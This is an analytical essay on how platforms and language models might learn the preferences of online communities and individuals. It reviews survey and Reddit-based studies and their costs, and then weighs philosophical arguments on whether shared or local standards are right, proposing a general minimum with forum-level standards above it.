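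Learning from votes is also impossible where there are hardly any. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, propose learning from the comments a community has accepted, without labels for how much members liked them. Their method finds past discussions similar to the current one and gives a new reply a high score if it resembles the replies people accepted there. On five subreddits with known votes, these scores tended to agree with members' preferences. Comparing a reply with everything the community had accepted worked less well than comparing it with accepted replies in similar discussions. Members of the same forum can want sympathy in one thread and a blunt answer in the next, so even a model trained for one community may miss differences between its discussions.

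## Why is it hard to collect individual preferences at scale?

A platform could ask users what they want from their communities instead of guessing. Researchers often ask such questions, and what they pay roughly indicates what it would cost a platform.

Epstein and colleagues paid 1,079 people about $15 each for an hour's work, or roughly $16,200 in total. Each person rated 30 posts, which comes to 32,370 ratings at about $0.50 each. Each rating covers all nineteen of Schwartz's values. The $0.50 leaves out recruitment fees and any pay for the one person in eight who started the survey but failed the attention checks or gave up, but it includes pay for time spent on some training and 25 extra questions.

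The table covers a hypothetical platform with 10 million users who each see 200 posts a day. Its figures are based on the assumption that these users work at the same speed for the same pay and take five seconds to answer a yes-or-no question.

| What the platform asks for | Time per user | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Value ratings of 30 posts, once | 1 hour | $150 million |
| Value ratings of 30 posts, every three months | 4 hours a year | $600 million a year |
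| Value ratings of every post | 6 hours 40 minutes a day | $1 billion a day |
| "Do you want more posts like this?" for every post | 17 minutes a day | $42 million a day |

Users might answer questions about their preferences without pay, but few volunteer much time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that on most platforms, at most a few per cent of users use ranking controls such as "see less".

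Thirty ratings per person also leave many gaps. The ratings in Epstein and colleagues' study covered only 0.6% of the possible combinations of a person and a post. Recommender systems often fill such gaps by finding users with similar tastes, which is easiest when people have rated the same things. But pairs of participants in this study had rated an average of only 0.17 posts in common, and about five pairs in six had none.

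People's answers also go out of date. In the ten-day YouTube study described earlier, participants whom the tool kept asking about their preferences refined them more than eleven times.

Collecting individual preferences also raises privacy concerns, because a record of what someone wants to see can reveal their religion, politics or health. Epstein and colleagues warn that measuring values could help advertisers target people, and that their system would send users' posts to an outside company, OpenAI.

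### What large surveys have found

A platform that can't ask everyone can ask a sample. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known example for language models. It was collected in late 2023 from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. They began each conversation by writing a prompt and scoring replies from up to four models, then continued with the model they liked best. Paying each participant £9 an hour for 70 minutes cost about £15,750, or £0.23 for each of the 68,371 replies they scored.

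Before the conversations, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how important it was for a model to be factual, creative, safe and so on. After each conversation, they asked how much the same qualities had mattered in choosing a favourite. The two sets of answers were only weakly correlated. People may still have described themselves accurately, since someone who cares about safety may ask for a soup recipe, where safety hardly comes up. The researchers suggest that the topics, the models or the design of the task may explain the gap. The weak correlation still means that a platform can't ask people once what they care about and assume the answer applies everywhere.

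No model was most people's favourite. In the US sample, the most popular one had a 45% chance of being someone's top choice when it appeared beside three others. A model can still win most head-to-head comparisons without being the first choice of a majority. If the three rivals were equally good, the usual formula for turning scores into choices implies that the most popular model would beat any one of them about 71% of the time.

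Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that a survey can only reveal preferences for the options it offers. Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the survey offers four replies and all are secular, a person who wanted a religious one can't show that by choosing among them.

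Researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four replies to each of 20 everyday prompts. Most prompts tested one of two contrasts from research on world values: traditional versus secular values, or economic and physical security versus self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both, but when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression.

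The paper reports that the models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences, meaning that 41% of people scored at least as high on both secular values and self-expression as the lowest-scoring model answers did. Some of the mismatch is probably noise. If the prompts were split evenly between the two contrasts, each person made only about seven choices on each, and anyone who clicked at random would tend to score near the middle, outside the models' range. But random clicking is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

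Zhang and colleagues then built a larger dataset, Community Alignment, from the same five countries. Despite its name, it isn't about online communities.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts judged by at least ten people | None | 2,582 |

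Participants earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, so collecting answers of this quality costs even more than the estimate in the table for the imaginary platform.

To make the choices more informative, they told a single model to write several replies at once that "represent diverse values". In tests on the everyday prompts, the share of four-reply sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%. Models fine-tuned on such varied replies also became much better at expressing whichever value they were trained towards. However, GPT-4o picked the preferred replies in that experiment, so the result shows only that varied options make a preference easier to learn, not that the method recovers what real people want.

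Feeds have the same problem. A platform that learns from clicks can't detect that someone would enjoy posts about beekeeping if it never shows them any.

### Can 25 questions replace hundreds?

A short questionnaire is cheaper if its questions are the ones that best distinguish people. To find them, Epstein and colleagues had 51 people rate the same 30 posts for all nineteen values. This gave 570 combinations of a post and a value, each with 51 ratings. The researchers then:

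1. subtracted the average rating from each combination, leaving only how far each person was above or below the others;
2. used principal component analysis to look for patterns in these differences (for example, people who find unusually much caring in one post might find unusually little achievement in another);
3. kept the 25 strongest patterns, which accounted for 86% of the disagreement;
4. took the combination of post and value that stood out most in each pattern, and turned it into a question.

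For each question, users see a post and rate how much it reflects one value. At ten seconds per question, the whole set would take about four minutes. Paying 10 million users for that time would cost about $10 million, compared with $150 million for the full hour.

The 86% is less impressive than it looks. With 51 people, there can be at most 50 such patterns, so the strongest 25 would account for more than half of the disagreement even if people disagreed at random.

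All 1,079 participants in the main study answered the 25 questions. For each value, the researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were a person's 25 answers and the fine-tuned GPT-4o's scores for the post. These forests produced the rise in rank correlation mentioned earlier, from 0.294 to 0.334.

This is a modest gain, and some of it may not come from the personal answers. GPT-4o was trained on ratings rounded to whole numbers, so its scores contain many ties. The forest's averages break these ties, and that alone could change a rank correlation. A fairer comparison would use a second forest that takes GPT-4o's scores as input but not the 25 answers.

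A bigger problem is that the questionnaire is meant for new users, but the researchers tested the forest on people's ratings of new posts after training it on other ratings by the same people. A set of 25 answers is almost enough to identify a person, so the forest may have partly learned to match individuals to their past ratings, which it couldn't do for someone who had just joined. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the questions would work with a different sample of raters.

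The questionnaire does seem to pick up general habits. The forest adjusted its predictions most for humility, although none of the 25 questions is about humility. Presumably some people see more of every value in a post than others do, and their answers about caring or tradition reveal this.

Even a perfect version would only predict which values a person finds in a post. To rank a feed, the platform would still need to know which of those values the person wants more of.

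### Letting users say what they want

Users can state their preferences directly with sliders, but when Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested a set of nineteen, people found it harder to recognise their feed after moving several. Users could also describe what they want in their own words.

*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds. A user might write, "New research on quantum computing, and European politics, but no outrage." A language model turns this into editable lists of sources and of things to include or avoid. GPT-4o then scores each post from those sources on how well it matches the user's preferences, from 0 to 10, and the tool removes posts that score 0. It ranks the rest by combining their scores with how recent and popular they are, in proportions the user chooses.

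Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days and made 36 feeds. Separate annotators compared posts from 14 of the feeds with the users' instructions. They judged 70% of the posts relevant or better and said another 7% should have been excluded. This comparison is a reasonable test of whether the tool follows instructions, but not of whether the instructions captured what the users wanted.

Participants often didn't write down their preferences, because some were hard to put into words or felt wrong to state. One participant tried to describe their sense of humour and found it "pretty hard to do". Another wanted fewer posts in which people recommend a tool they like, but couldn't say what distinguished these from ordinary posts. A third wanted to see less about a war that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when others had to live through it. Several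 asked to give examples of posts they liked or disliked instead of describing their preferences.

Behaviour can also mislead a platform. One participant said that liking a post is different from wanting to see more like it, and was relieved that likes had no effect on a Bonsai feed. Another, an academic, followed certain colleagues mainly to avoid seeming rude. So a platform can't rely on clicks and follows alone, or on stated preferences alone, to learn what people want.

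Four of the fifteen participants worked hard on their feeds and thought the effort was worthwhile. Five were content with the first version and made few changes. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either gave up or started another. A typical user would probably put in less effort, because all fifteen had volunteered to try a new kind of feed and all but one were academics.

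Plain-language instructions also require more computation than sliders. A platform can score a post once for nineteen values and use those scores for everyone, whatever weights they choose. Bonsai has to score the post again for every feed, because every feed has its own instructions. If 10 million users each saw 200 posts a day, Bonsai would have to make at least 2 billion judgements daily.

### Using the community as a stand-in

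Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) consider it infeasible for academic researchers to collect extensive preferences from each person, so in *ComPO* they use subreddits' votes instead. They want a language model to answer a question in the way a particular subreddit would like.

Each training example contains a subreddit's name, a question someone posted there, and two of the replies. A reply counts as preferred if it received at least twice as many votes as the other despite appearing later. The timing condition is sensible because early comments have an advantage. The dataset has about 1.4 million such pairs from 187 subreddits.

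Kumar and colleagues first trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to imitate the preferred replies. They then used direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. The only unusual step was to put the subreddit's name before every question, so at both stages the model could learn that members of r/AskHistorians and r/history prefer different answers to the same question.

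To test it, they told GPT-4 which subreddit a question came from and asked which of two answers would get more upvotes there. They compared their model with an otherwise similar model that had never been given subreddit names. They also compared their model's answers for the correct subreddit with its answers for a random subreddit on the same broad topic.

| Topic | Model with names beat model without | Answer for a random subreddit beat answer for the correct one |
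|---|---|---|
| History | 62% | 44% |
| Politics | 60% | 41% |
| Finance | 57% | 48% |
| Science | 56% | 44% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55% | 46% |

Human judges also preferred the model with names overall, though their results for history were mixed. Across eight subreddits, they chose it 46.5% of the time and the model without names 37.1% of the time, and called the rest ties. The gap was largest in r/Conservative (50.6% against 27.6%). But only 13% of the judges used the subreddit daily, and they agreed with one another only moderately, so the comparison partly tested what outsiders think a subreddit likes.

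Knowing the subreddit's name adds little when models predict votes. Kumar and colleagues also trained models to pick the preferred reply from a pair, and adding the name improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the topic. One reason is that models can often infer the subreddit from the question, as the pooled models that Goyal and colleagues trained probably could from the comments. In ComPO, the name helped less when the subreddit was easier to guess from the question.

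None of this shows that individual members are happier with the answers. Reddit doesn't release individual votes, so Kumar and colleagues had to treat each subreddit as if its members all wanted the same thing. They acknowledge that this could marginalise members whose preferences differ from the majority's.

### Do members of a community want the same things?

Suppose a running forum has 100 members who all vote. Eighty enjoy jokes about injuries, and 20 can't stand them. A model that always predicts the majority's view is right about 80% of members, but it is wrong about the same 20 people every time. If each joke annoyed a different 20 people, the model would be just as accurate, but every member would see mostly jokes they liked.

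A Reddit score doesn't show whether a community is divided or united. A joke with 80 upvotes and 20 downvotes has a score of 60, and so does a joke with 60 upvotes and no downvotes.

Lin and Wei try to recover some of this information in CommunityBench. They estimate each comment's upvotes and downvotes from its score and the proportion of upvotes on the post above it. They then ask models to predict how a community's upvotes would divide among about four comments. On average, the upvotes were spread about as widely as if three comments had been equally popular, so there was often no clear favourite. The models predicted this division badly. Even Grok-4, which ranked the comments best, had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the estimated order. The division of upvotes also doesn't directly measure disagreement between people, because one member can upvote every comment.

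Models can recognise what communities talk about. When Lin and Wei gave GPT-4o a question, some replies and each reply's popularity, it picked the right community from a list 84% of the time. But it did nearly as well without the popularity figures, so it was apparently recognising the topic rather than the community's taste.

Preferences are no more uniform in larger groups. Zhang and colleagues found that each combination of values they tested had supporters in all five countries they studied. In PRISM, people who asked models almost the same question, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers.

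Knowing someone's demographic group does little to help predict how they will rate a text. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people, who had judged how polite, offensive, intimate, safe or positive various texts were. Giving a model each rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little for people whose other ratings it had seen, but giving it an ID number for each rater helped much more. For people whose ratings it had not seen, demographics added almost nothing.

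The researchers found that the demographic details had helped mainly with raters who had a unique combination of them. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her like an ID number. The answers to the 25 calibration questions could have identified raters in the same way, which is why testing on new people matters so much. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), an earlier study with some of the same researchers, had reached a similar result for toxic comments. Its title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average explains what each member does.

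Membership in an online community should be a better guide to someone's preferences than age or gender, because people choose which communities to join. Someone who reads r/AskHistorians every day has already shown some patience for long answers. But most people belong to several communities, and the same person may love jokes on a gaming forum and resent them on a history forum. This is a problem when a platform combines posts from all of a person's communities in a single feed, but not when it ranks comments within one forum.

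Lin and Wei suggest treating each person as a combination of several group identities. They fine-tuned a small model on their Reddit data and used it to predict individuals' answers to social surveys. It did better than models prompted with a person's demographic details, and it did best when it used all of a person's identities together. The most important identity varied by subject. For example, religion mattered most for questions about citizenship, and social status for questions about the role of government. These results are encouraging, but Lin and Wei compared a fine-tuned model with prompted ones, so the fine-tuning itself may explain some of the advantage.

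A platform doesn't have to choose between the group and the individual. A standard statistical method starts from the group's average and moves towards the person's own as their ratings accumulate:

*prediction = (n × personal average + k × group average) / (n + k)*

Here *n* is the number of ratings the person has given, and *k* is the number of personal ratings that the group's average is worth. Suppose the running forum gives injury jokes an average of 4 out of 6, but Sam, who has a bad knee, gives them 1. If *k* is 4, the prediction for Sam changes like this:

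| Sam's ratings so far | Prediction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1.5 |

The right *k* is the variance of one person's ratings around their own average, divided by the variance of members' averages around the group's average. It is large when members mostly agree but each person's ratings vary a lot, so the group's average should get a lot of weight. When members differ sharply but each rates consistently, *k* is small, and a few ratings from Sam are more useful than thousands from everyone else.

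Group data is therefore most useful for newcomers, for communities whose members agree, and for deciding what belongs in the group's own forum. It is least useful for people like Sam, who differ from the group in a consistent way but rarely say so. If Sam stops reading the threads with injury jokes instead of voting them down, *n* stays at zero and the platform keeps predicting 4.

Usual measures of success, such as average satisfaction, can hide harm to a minority. Kirk and colleagues simulated small groups of Americans choosing one language model for everybody. When 100 white participants chose, the population as a whole seemed slightly better off than when 100 representative participants did, but non-white people were worse off. A platform that looked only at average satisfaction would have picked the model chosen by the white participants. To notice the problem, it would need to ask some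 people individually, including those who rarely vote, and check which of them its errors affect most.

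## Does being shared, widely or locally, make a standard right?

A platform that knew exactly what every member of a forum liked, and which values people recognise in every country, would still have to decide what to promote. Both kinds of knowledge describe what people care about, but it takes a further argument to show that the platform should act on it.

### From "is" to "ought"

In the eighteenth century, David Hume noticed that writers on morality would describe how things are, then start telling readers what they ought to do, without explaining the step in between. He wrote this in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. On the usual reading, he meant that purely factual premises can't entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Philosophers call this the is–ought gap.

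Here is the gap in an argument about a running forum:

1. Members of the forum upvote jokes about injuries.
2. Therefore, the platform ought to show more jokes about injuries.

The conclusion follows only with an extra premise, such as "a platform ought to show members more of what they upvote". That premise may be true, but votes on jokes, however many, aren't evidence about what platforms owe people.

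An argument from a universal list of values also needs the premise that platforms ought to favour what most people value. Without it, the fact that most societies rank benevolence near the top of Schwartz's list gives a platform no reason to favour benevolent posts. Wide agreement can't make a standard right by itself, since people in many societies once accepted slavery.

Some philosophers think certain facts entail an "ought". In 1964, John Searle argued that if Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars, then Jones ought to pay. Joining a forum might similarly count as promising to follow its rules, but clicking "join" is a weak promise, and it can't bind people who never joined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) also raises a problem for anyone who thinks all moral authority comes from agreements. They have to explain why people should keep their agreements,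 and a prior agreement to keep agreements would raise the same question.

### Would moral relativism close the gap?

The term "moral relativism" covers two claims. Descriptive relativism is the claim that societies have deep and widespread moral disagreements, which matter more than whatever they agree on. Metaethical relativism is the claim that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. Opponents of the metaethical claim, whom the encyclopedia calls objectivists, think moral judgments are ordinarily true or false for everyone.

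Schwartz's surveys provide evidence only about the descriptive claim, and that evidence is indirect, because two people who care equally about benevolence can still disagree about abortion.

If metaethical relativism were true, a forum's approval might make a comment right in that forum. But people belong to many groups at once, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone whose religion and nation have opposite values on abortion. A relativist has to explain which group counts, and a subreddit that someone recently joined seems a poor candidate.

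The relativist must also explain what happens when a member challenges the group's basic standards. If the group's opinion decides what is right, the dissenter is wrong by definition. The relativist could reply that people can misunderstand their own code, and that right and wrong depend on what its fundamental standards imply. A member of a history forum could then argue that upvoting a popular myth was a mistake, given how much the forum values accuracy. But the relativist would then have to give up votes as the final authority, and relativism appealed to platforms because it let them treat votes that way.

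Relativism doesn't show that platforms should leave forums alone. If moral truth varies between groups, "people ought to be tolerant" may be false for some of them. If a company's own moral code required it to impose its taste on everybody, doing so would be right by that code. The philosopher David Wong comes closer to supporting tolerance by adding a principle that people should not interfere with others unless they could justify the interference to those others. That principle is appealing, but the case for tolerance then rests mostly on it rather than on relativism, and an objectivist could accept it too.

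### Norms that nobody likes

A norm can also survive without its followers' support. In Cristina Bicchieri's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarises, people follow a social norm when they expect others to follow it and believe others think people should follow it. Neither condition requires anyone to like the norm.

The encyclopedia describes a study in which the landlords interviewed were all willing to rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Members of an abusive forum could make the same mistake. Each might find the insults tiresome, assume everyone else enjoys them, and post more to fit in.

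Votes are a better guide to members' views than comments, because members can vote without anyone seeing how they voted. But a high score suggests to members that others approve, so a few enthusiastic voters could sustain the false impression, and a tool that highlighted the highest-scoring insults would strengthen it. A platform could test for this by asking members privately what they think of the insults and what they believe others think. If the two sets of answers differed, publishing them might do more good than any new rule.

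### The case for local standards

People who build something together have some claim to run it as they like. If volunteers spend years making a forum for serious answers about Roman history, a visitor who prefers more jokes has no right to demand them. But members may never have chosen their norms. Social norms are usually the unplanned result of many people's behaviour, and Reddit's moderators often want members to have less of a say than members want. A rule that members debated and adopted therefore has a stronger claim to respect than a pattern that a model has learned from their votes.

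Members also know what their forum is for. A chess player can see that a comment giving away the solution has ruined the puzzle, while an outsider may think it helpful. This is a good reason to trust members about what serves their purpose, but not about whether the purpose is good, since people who gather to harass someone may also know what serves theirs.

Another argument is that people who stay in a community have accepted its standards to some extent, because quitting a subreddit takes a second and anyone can start a rival. This is much less convincing when the forum is the only active one for people with a rare disease. Leaving also distorts the record of what members want. If 80 members of the running forum like injury jokes and the 20 who hate them leave, approval rises from 80% to 100% although nobody has changed their mind.

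Finally, a standard presented as general may reflect only one culture's taste. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, compared language models' answers to survey questions before and after alignment training, which is meant to steer a model towards what people want. They measured the distance between each model's answers and those of real respondents, with 0 meaning identical. For one model, Gemma 7B, alignment training increased the distance from 0.36 to 0.52 for Americans and from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japanese respondents. The distance also increased for almost all the other models they tested.

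This should worry anyone who hopes that a model trained to please people in general will represent them. But it doesn't show that the newer answers were worse, because a model that copied public opinion would copy its prejudices too. A local standard can also impose the taste of a forum's majority on its other members.

### The case for shared standards

Widely shared standards matter most to people with no say in a forum, such as non-members it mocks and minorities within it who can be outvoted every time. A rule that applies everywhere gives them something to appeal to.

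However, the protection comes from what the rule requires, and a rule can be popular everywhere without protecting anyone. Many social norms discriminate against women and minorities. A platform that took humanity's average opinion as its standard might protect some groups less well than a kind, well-run forum does.

A widely shared standard gives critics a basis for telling a community that it is wrong. Defenders of local standards reply that critics can often appeal to the community's own values. Opponents of slavery in the United States did this before the Civil War, and progress came partly from people accepting what their existing values implied. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it isn't obvious that all moral progress works this way. If a forum's members consistently enjoy cruelty, a critic would find very little in their values to appeal to.

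Shared standards also make it easier to compare forums, but a scale can be consistent without being a moral standard. Schwartz's list of values, for example, includes power over people, and a score of 6 for power does not make a post good or bad.

### Two difficult forums

The forum r/RoastMe rewards abuse, but people there post photographs of themselves and ask strangers to insult them. Members of a hypothetical second forum might insult strangers whose photographs they found on social media. The winning comments on the two forums might be identical.

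The arguments for local standards work fairly well for r/RoastMe. The people in the photographs asked for the insults, know what the forum is for and can leave, so a general rule against insults would wrongly shut it down. None of this is true of the strangers insulted on the other forum, who never joined, have no vote and may not know it exists, so a rule of following the votes would wrongly approve of that forum. The deciding factor is whether the target agreed, which a model can't tell from the insult. So when GPT-4o classified some highly upvoted comments as personal attacks that deserved downvotes, that didn't settle whether the communities were wrong to like them.

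Agreeing to be insulted doesn't always make the insults acceptable. A fourteen-year-old may ask r/RoastMe for insults without understanding what they will be like, and an adult may ask out of despair. The forum therefore needs some protections that its voters might not choose.

In the second case, which is invented, a support group for people with chronic fatigue forbids suggesting treatments. A newcomer describes a terrible week, and someone replies, "Have you tried cutting out sugar? It worked wonders for my sister." Most people would call this helpful, but the group's members have heard such advice dozens of times, usually from people who seem to think the members would be well by now if they had tried harder.

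The group's standard looks better than the general one here, and defending it doesn't require relativism. As Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, points out, societies can differ because they apply the same basic values under different conditions. Everyone involved wants to care for the newcomer, and the members know more about how to do it. (Relativists reply that this can't explain every moral disagreement, such as whether it is wrong to eat animals.)

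The rule could still go too far. If someone in the group writes that they have just swallowed forty pills, the right reply is to tell them to call an ambulance, regardless of the rule about treatments. The rule also keeps treatment ideas from members who want them, though a link to another forum would solve most of that.

### A general minimum with local standards above it

A general minimum that protects everybody, with each forum setting its own standards above it, gives good results in both cases. Several philosophers hold roughly similar views. Wong thinks there can be more than one true morality, but that human nature limits which ones qualify. In his view, any plausible morality has to include some form of reciprocity, because people are somewhat selfish and still have to cooperate. Philippa Foot argued that some judgments are true for everyone, such as that the Nazi attempt to exterminate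 the Jews was wrong, while others may be true only by a particular society's standards.

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that people should distribute a good according to what it means to them. A society that sees medical care as meant for the sick should give it to those who need it, and a society that sees prizes as rewards for merit should give them to those who deserve them. In his view, injustice often arises when people use one good to get another that should be distributed on different grounds, as when the rich buy political office.

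Walzer's idea extends naturally to upvotes. If a history forum treats a highlighted answer as an honour for accuracy, neither the writer's fame nor the advertising revenue from the post should help to win it.

Walzer's theory depends on people sharing an understanding of what each good means, and often they don't. Members may treat a highlighted comment as a reward for being funny, while moderators treat it as an example for newcomers. Shared understandings can also be ugly. Walzer accepted that in a society whose members truly shared a belief in caste, justice would follow caste. Many readers took this as a reason to reject the theory.

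In *Thick and Thin* (1994), Walzer recalled watching people march on television in Prague in 1989 with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He knew at once what they meant and supported them, although he might have disagreed with them about how to run a health service. The "thin" morality that different societies share consists mainly of prohibitions on things like murder, torture and tyranny. Each society's "thick" morality includes everything else, and Walzer thought it came first. He thought people grow up with a full morality and discover, usually in a crisis, that parts of it overlap with other people's, rather than starting from a few universal rules and adding local detail.

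If he's right, no platform can write its minimum standards in perfectly neutral language. Nearly everyone opposes cruelty, but it takes local knowledge to see that a comment on r/RoastMe isn't cruel and that advice about sugar might be.

A ranking system should apply the minimum as a filter, before it counts any votes. Suppose a system instead subtracts 50 points from a comment that threatens someone. A threat with 400 upvotes would still have 350 points and might top the page. The minimum would then protect people least in forums whose members upvote threats the most.

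### Who sets the minimum?

The company that owns a platform usually decides which content standards apply, within the law. One alternative is to use rules that governments have already agreed on. *MAVEN* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does something like this in a system for scoring news and social media posts that contain images and text. Its six main values are peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. It connects each one to documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the two international covenants that made many of the Declaration's rights legally binding, and to Schwartz's values.

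A post gets a score from −2 (strongly violates the value) to 2 (strongly supports it) on each of the six values, and from −1 to 1 on each of 72 narrower indicators. A post that condemns a violation counts as supporting the value, which avoids the problem that may have made r/vegan look hostile to conformity.

The case for calling human rights documents universal differs from the case for Schwartz's list. Schwartz found that people in many countries recognise similar values, but this didn't require them to agree to anything. A treaty records a commitment, so people can hold a government to it even if its citizens' values change. A commitment therefore seems a better basis for a minimum standard, which is supposed to constrain people who would rather ignore it.

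But the agreement was between governments, and not all of them joined it. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948. A year earlier, the American Anthropological Association had objected that moral values are relative to cultures. The United States signed the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights in 1977 but has never ratified it. These treaties also mainly bind states, so applying them to a subreddit's moderators requires a further argument.

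MAVEN also goes well beyond the treaties. Six experts, two from East Asia, two from Europe, one from Africa and one from the United States, chose the 72 indicators with the help of AI. The indicators include "inner peace" and "urban-rural development", which are hardly part of a moral minimum. One of the researchers works at a state laboratory at People's Daily Online, the website of the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. This doesn't make the list biased, and it does reward competitive elections and independent media. But it is easy to see why a forum of Chinese dissidents might want to know who wrote the definition of free speech, which includes a balance against "public order and security". (The treaty on civil and political rights allows similar restrictions.)

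Eight annotators reviewed 600 items together and discussed the difficult ones. When they later rated the same items independently, their exact agreement averaged 85%. Because they had already discussed the items, this is little evidence of how much strangers would agree.

Zhao and colleagues state that MAVEN is for diagnosing media content and not for "ranking, filtering, or sanctioning human expression", and they warn that someone could use it for censorship. The warning is sensible, but the limit on use would be hard to enforce because anyone with the scores could sort posts by them. They themselves discuss the cost of using part of the method in "high-throughput moderation pipelines".

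### Asking for reasons

A platform could also build its standards by asking people why they approve of something, as well as whether they do. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried this with 500 Americans in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* Each participant chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl asking what to do about a possible abortion, and said what the chatbot should consider in its reply.

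GPT-4 then interviewed them. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about their own past choices and what they had paid attention to. It turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of what someone with that value looks for. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among women who had considered an abortion. The cards are much more specific than Schwartz's values, and 97% of participants produced one.

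Next, participants read stories about people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers recorded the second value as wiser in that context. They then ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm Google developed for web pages. Under this method, if some people judge A wiser than B, and others judge C wiser than A, C gains support from both judgments. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links. Informed Autonomy rose towards the top as more people's judgments came in, but slipped slightly when the researchers simply counted votes.

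Afterwards, 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. That's impressive for topics like abortion, but the question made it easy to say yes. Participants saw their value between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, so they knew theirs hadn't been ranked last.

The stories are a bigger weakness. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and a good writer can make many changes look wise. The researchers acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results. They could check by having GPT-4 write equally persuasive stories for the reverse changes. If participants endorsed those too, the graph would mostly reflect GPT-4's persuasiveness. The researchers also acknowledge that the method might not work as well in countries with very different cultures.

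Even a perfect version wouldn't cross the is–ought gap, because "most participants judged this value wiser" is another fact about participants. But reasons give a critic something to examine. If members of the chronic fatigue group say they ban advice because it makes people feel blamed, others can ask whether advice has that effect and whether a gentler rule would work. Members of the forum that mocks strangers may say their targets deserve it, and others can ask why they think so.

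### Three kinds of pluralism

A platform might try to avoid choosing a single standard. Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways for a language model to do so, which could apply when someone asks a chatbot whether to tell their boss about a past addiction.

| Kind of pluralism | What the chatbot does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents every reasonable answer | Someone has to decide what is reasonable |
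| Steerable | Answers from a chosen perspective, such as that of a recovery forum | Someone has to decide which perspectives to allow, and the model may stereotype them |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would | Someone has to choose the population, and harmful opinions appear in proportion to their popularity |

Learning a forum's standards is closest to the steerable kind. But a model can imitate a group's decisions without following its principles. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of decisions in organisations, found that in one domain, models with similarly accurate outputs differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the organisation's.

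The is–ought gap is easiest to see in the distributional kind. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls it a "descriptive approach", and the fact that people believe something doesn't show that a chatbot should repeat it. The Overton kind has a subtler version of the problem. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is some evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". A popular prejudice could pass the second test, which is why they allow additional top-down restrictions, such as safety rules.

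They also discuss how to combine the preferences of a "jury" of people who disagree. If *uᵢ* is how much person *i* likes a comment and there are *n* people, one family of formulas is:

*group score = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))*

When α is 0, this is the ordinary average. As α rises, the people who like the comment least count for more, until only the unhappiest person matters. (At α = 1 the formula breaks down, and the geometric mean takes its place.) Suppose that 80 members of the running forum rate an injury joke 5 and the other 20 rate it 1, while everyone rates a training tip 4:

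| α | Injury joke | Training tip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Extremely large | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The joke wins only when α is close to 0. The members' ratings are the same in every row, so they can't determine which row to use. Someone has to decide how much the enjoyment of 80 people can make up for the irritation of 20. The members could vote on α, but they would first need a rule for counting those votes, and the 80 might well choose a rule that suits them.
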